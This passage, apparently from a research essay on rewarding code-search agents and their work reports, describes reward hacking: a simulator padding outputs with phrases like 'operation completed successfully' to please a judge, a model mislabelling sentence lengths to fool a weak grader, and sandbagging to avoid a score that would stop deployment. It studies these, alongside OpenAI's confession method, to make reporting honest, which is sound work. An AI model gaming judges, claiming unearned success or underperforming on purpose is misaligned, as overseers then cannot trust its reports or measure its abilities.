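*CodeGrep*'s early line score had a larger loophole because it counted ranges instead of lines. A range matched if it covered at least half of a gold range, and precision was the share of ranges that matched. If the 40 gold lines formed one block, a range covering all 1,000 lines would have scored perfectly. The researchers dropped the line score for other reasons. The coding agent's editing tool took only file paths, and many of the files that counted as relevant had no gold line ranges.

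The results are good for search and modest for repair:

- **SWE-grep** matched or beat leading models on Cognition's own search test and took about a tenth of the time. On a set of hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, an agent that used it solved the same number of tasks, but faster.
- **CODESCOUT** raised a small model's F1 for functions from 13% to 37% on SWE-bench Verified, if one takes the untrained score from Zhang and colleagues' comparison. GPT-5 reached 55% with the same tools and no special training.
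- **FastContext**'s small trained model raised the share of tasks solved by 1.4 to 5.0 percentage points, depending on the benchmark and the main agent. The often-quoted maximum of 5.5 points came from using GPT-5.4 as the searcher, without this training.
- **CodeGrep** helped an agent solve 135 of 500 tasks instead of 129, which could be chance. On the 96 tasks solved both with and without it, the agent used 15% fewer tokens.

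FastContext's training shows why F1 should not be read alone. F1 for functions barely changed, from 37.8% in the untrained small model to 38.5% in the fully trained one, but recall rose from 47% to 68% and precision fell from 37% to 33%. The model had learned to return broader lists. Nearly all of this change came before training with the reward, when the model learned to imitate searches by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

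The required format can also affect the score more than the quality of the search does. Sutawika and colleagues first had their model write its answer as plain text, but parsing errors made the reward unreliable, so they switched to a function with fixed fields. With that function, GPT-5's F1 for files was 3%, and it rose to 78% once the researchers added a reminder to submit, so the first score was almost useless as a measure of how well GPT-5 searches.

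### A useful list and a truthful one

These search models are meant to produce a list for the coding agent to use, and a location guessed correctly from memory is as useful to that agent as one found by reading. None of the four rewards penalises a correct entry for code the model never opened. A context report, by contrast, is meant to describe work the agent has already done. An agent trained on the same rewards would learn to submit whatever list matches the answer key, regardless of what it had read.

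The answer keys are also a problem. CODESCOUT and FastContext take theirs from the accepted patch, which requires no extra work but covers only the code that the developers changed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these keys may give too little credit to supporting code, such as callers and configuration files. In the requests example, the developers called `to_native_string` without changing its definition, so an agent that read, used and listed the definition would lose precision. This penalty would train agents to leave out dependencies, which the agents in the vulnerability study already tended to omit.

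*CodeGrep* adds files that earlier agents opened and then discussed at some length, if a language model judged them relevant. This brings in supporting files, but it partly rewards a model for reading what other agents read, whether or not the repair needed those files.

### When reassuring words raise the score

Unlike line ranges, work reports need a judge, often another language model, so training can reward how a report is worded. Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluator rewards the report instead of the work if it credits claims of success without checking the records. Their example is a model that simulates an agent's environment by predicting what a terminal or another tool would return.

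In the original paper, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a judge scored each of the simulator's predictions from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factual accuracy. During training, the simulator learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Yang and colleagues summarise this as higher scores without better predictions. The original paper supports their summary but gives no figures for the size of the effect.

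The developers made three changes. They mixed in a reward from programs that check whether an output is right, at a ratio of one to nine. They told the judge to require an exact match wherever the correct output is fixed, as when a command prints a file. They also showed the judge only the predicted output, without the model's reasoning.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a similar case, in which no model was trained. The judge favoured certain keywords, so a program that automatically rewrote an agent's instructions made the agent begin every explanation with a paragraph full of them. The judge agreed with human labels in 80% of cases on the small set used to tune it, but in only 52% on the full set.

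Bare line ranges cannot contain such phrases. If each entry also included a reason, as in the vulnerability study, and a model judged those reasons, the problem would return.

### A separate reward for honesty

If one reward covers both the work and the model's account of it, admitting a fault can lower that reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward the two separately. After the model has answered, a system message asks for a second output, the confession. It lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and reports any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can admit it without losing the reward it got by cheating.

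OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That percentage is of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of all cases, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge for both outputs. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge counted badly, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting bad answers, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

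In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this by arguing that training favours the easiest way to get reward. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the judge, training on the answer favours fooling the judge. A false denial in the confession might also succeed half the time, but a true admission is easy to check because the model can show exactly how it cheated. If the judge accepts that admission more than half the time, the model gets more reward for being honest.

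The argument depends on the judge being able to confirm a true account more easily than it can be fooled by a false one. OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept and notes that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. Most missed confessions came from genuine confusion, and a model that doesn't know it made a mistake can't confess it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) raises the concern that confession training could in theory make the model's ordinary work worse, because it changes the weights used for that work. Its method instead trains an honest reporter in a small add-on that is switched off while the main model answers.

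Applied to a context report, OpenAI's design would score the list separately from the patch and add an entry for fixes written from memory. An agent could then admit that it had remembered a fix without losing any reward for the patch. But the log cannot show whether the agent actually relied on a file it claims to have used, so being honest about that may not be easier than lying.

Barak and colleagues' follow-up results suggest that this is a real weakness. After training, models that had misbehaved were more likely to admit it clearly. But results appeared to worsen on a test for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly, in this case to avoid a high score that would stop its deployment. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but did not say why. In tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitor that read the confession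 often did worse than one that read the model's reasoning, although in some cases confessions helped. Confessions cover broken instructions, and a hint can influence a model without the model breaking any. To reward honest lists, developers would have to ask about influence directly and find some way to check the answer.
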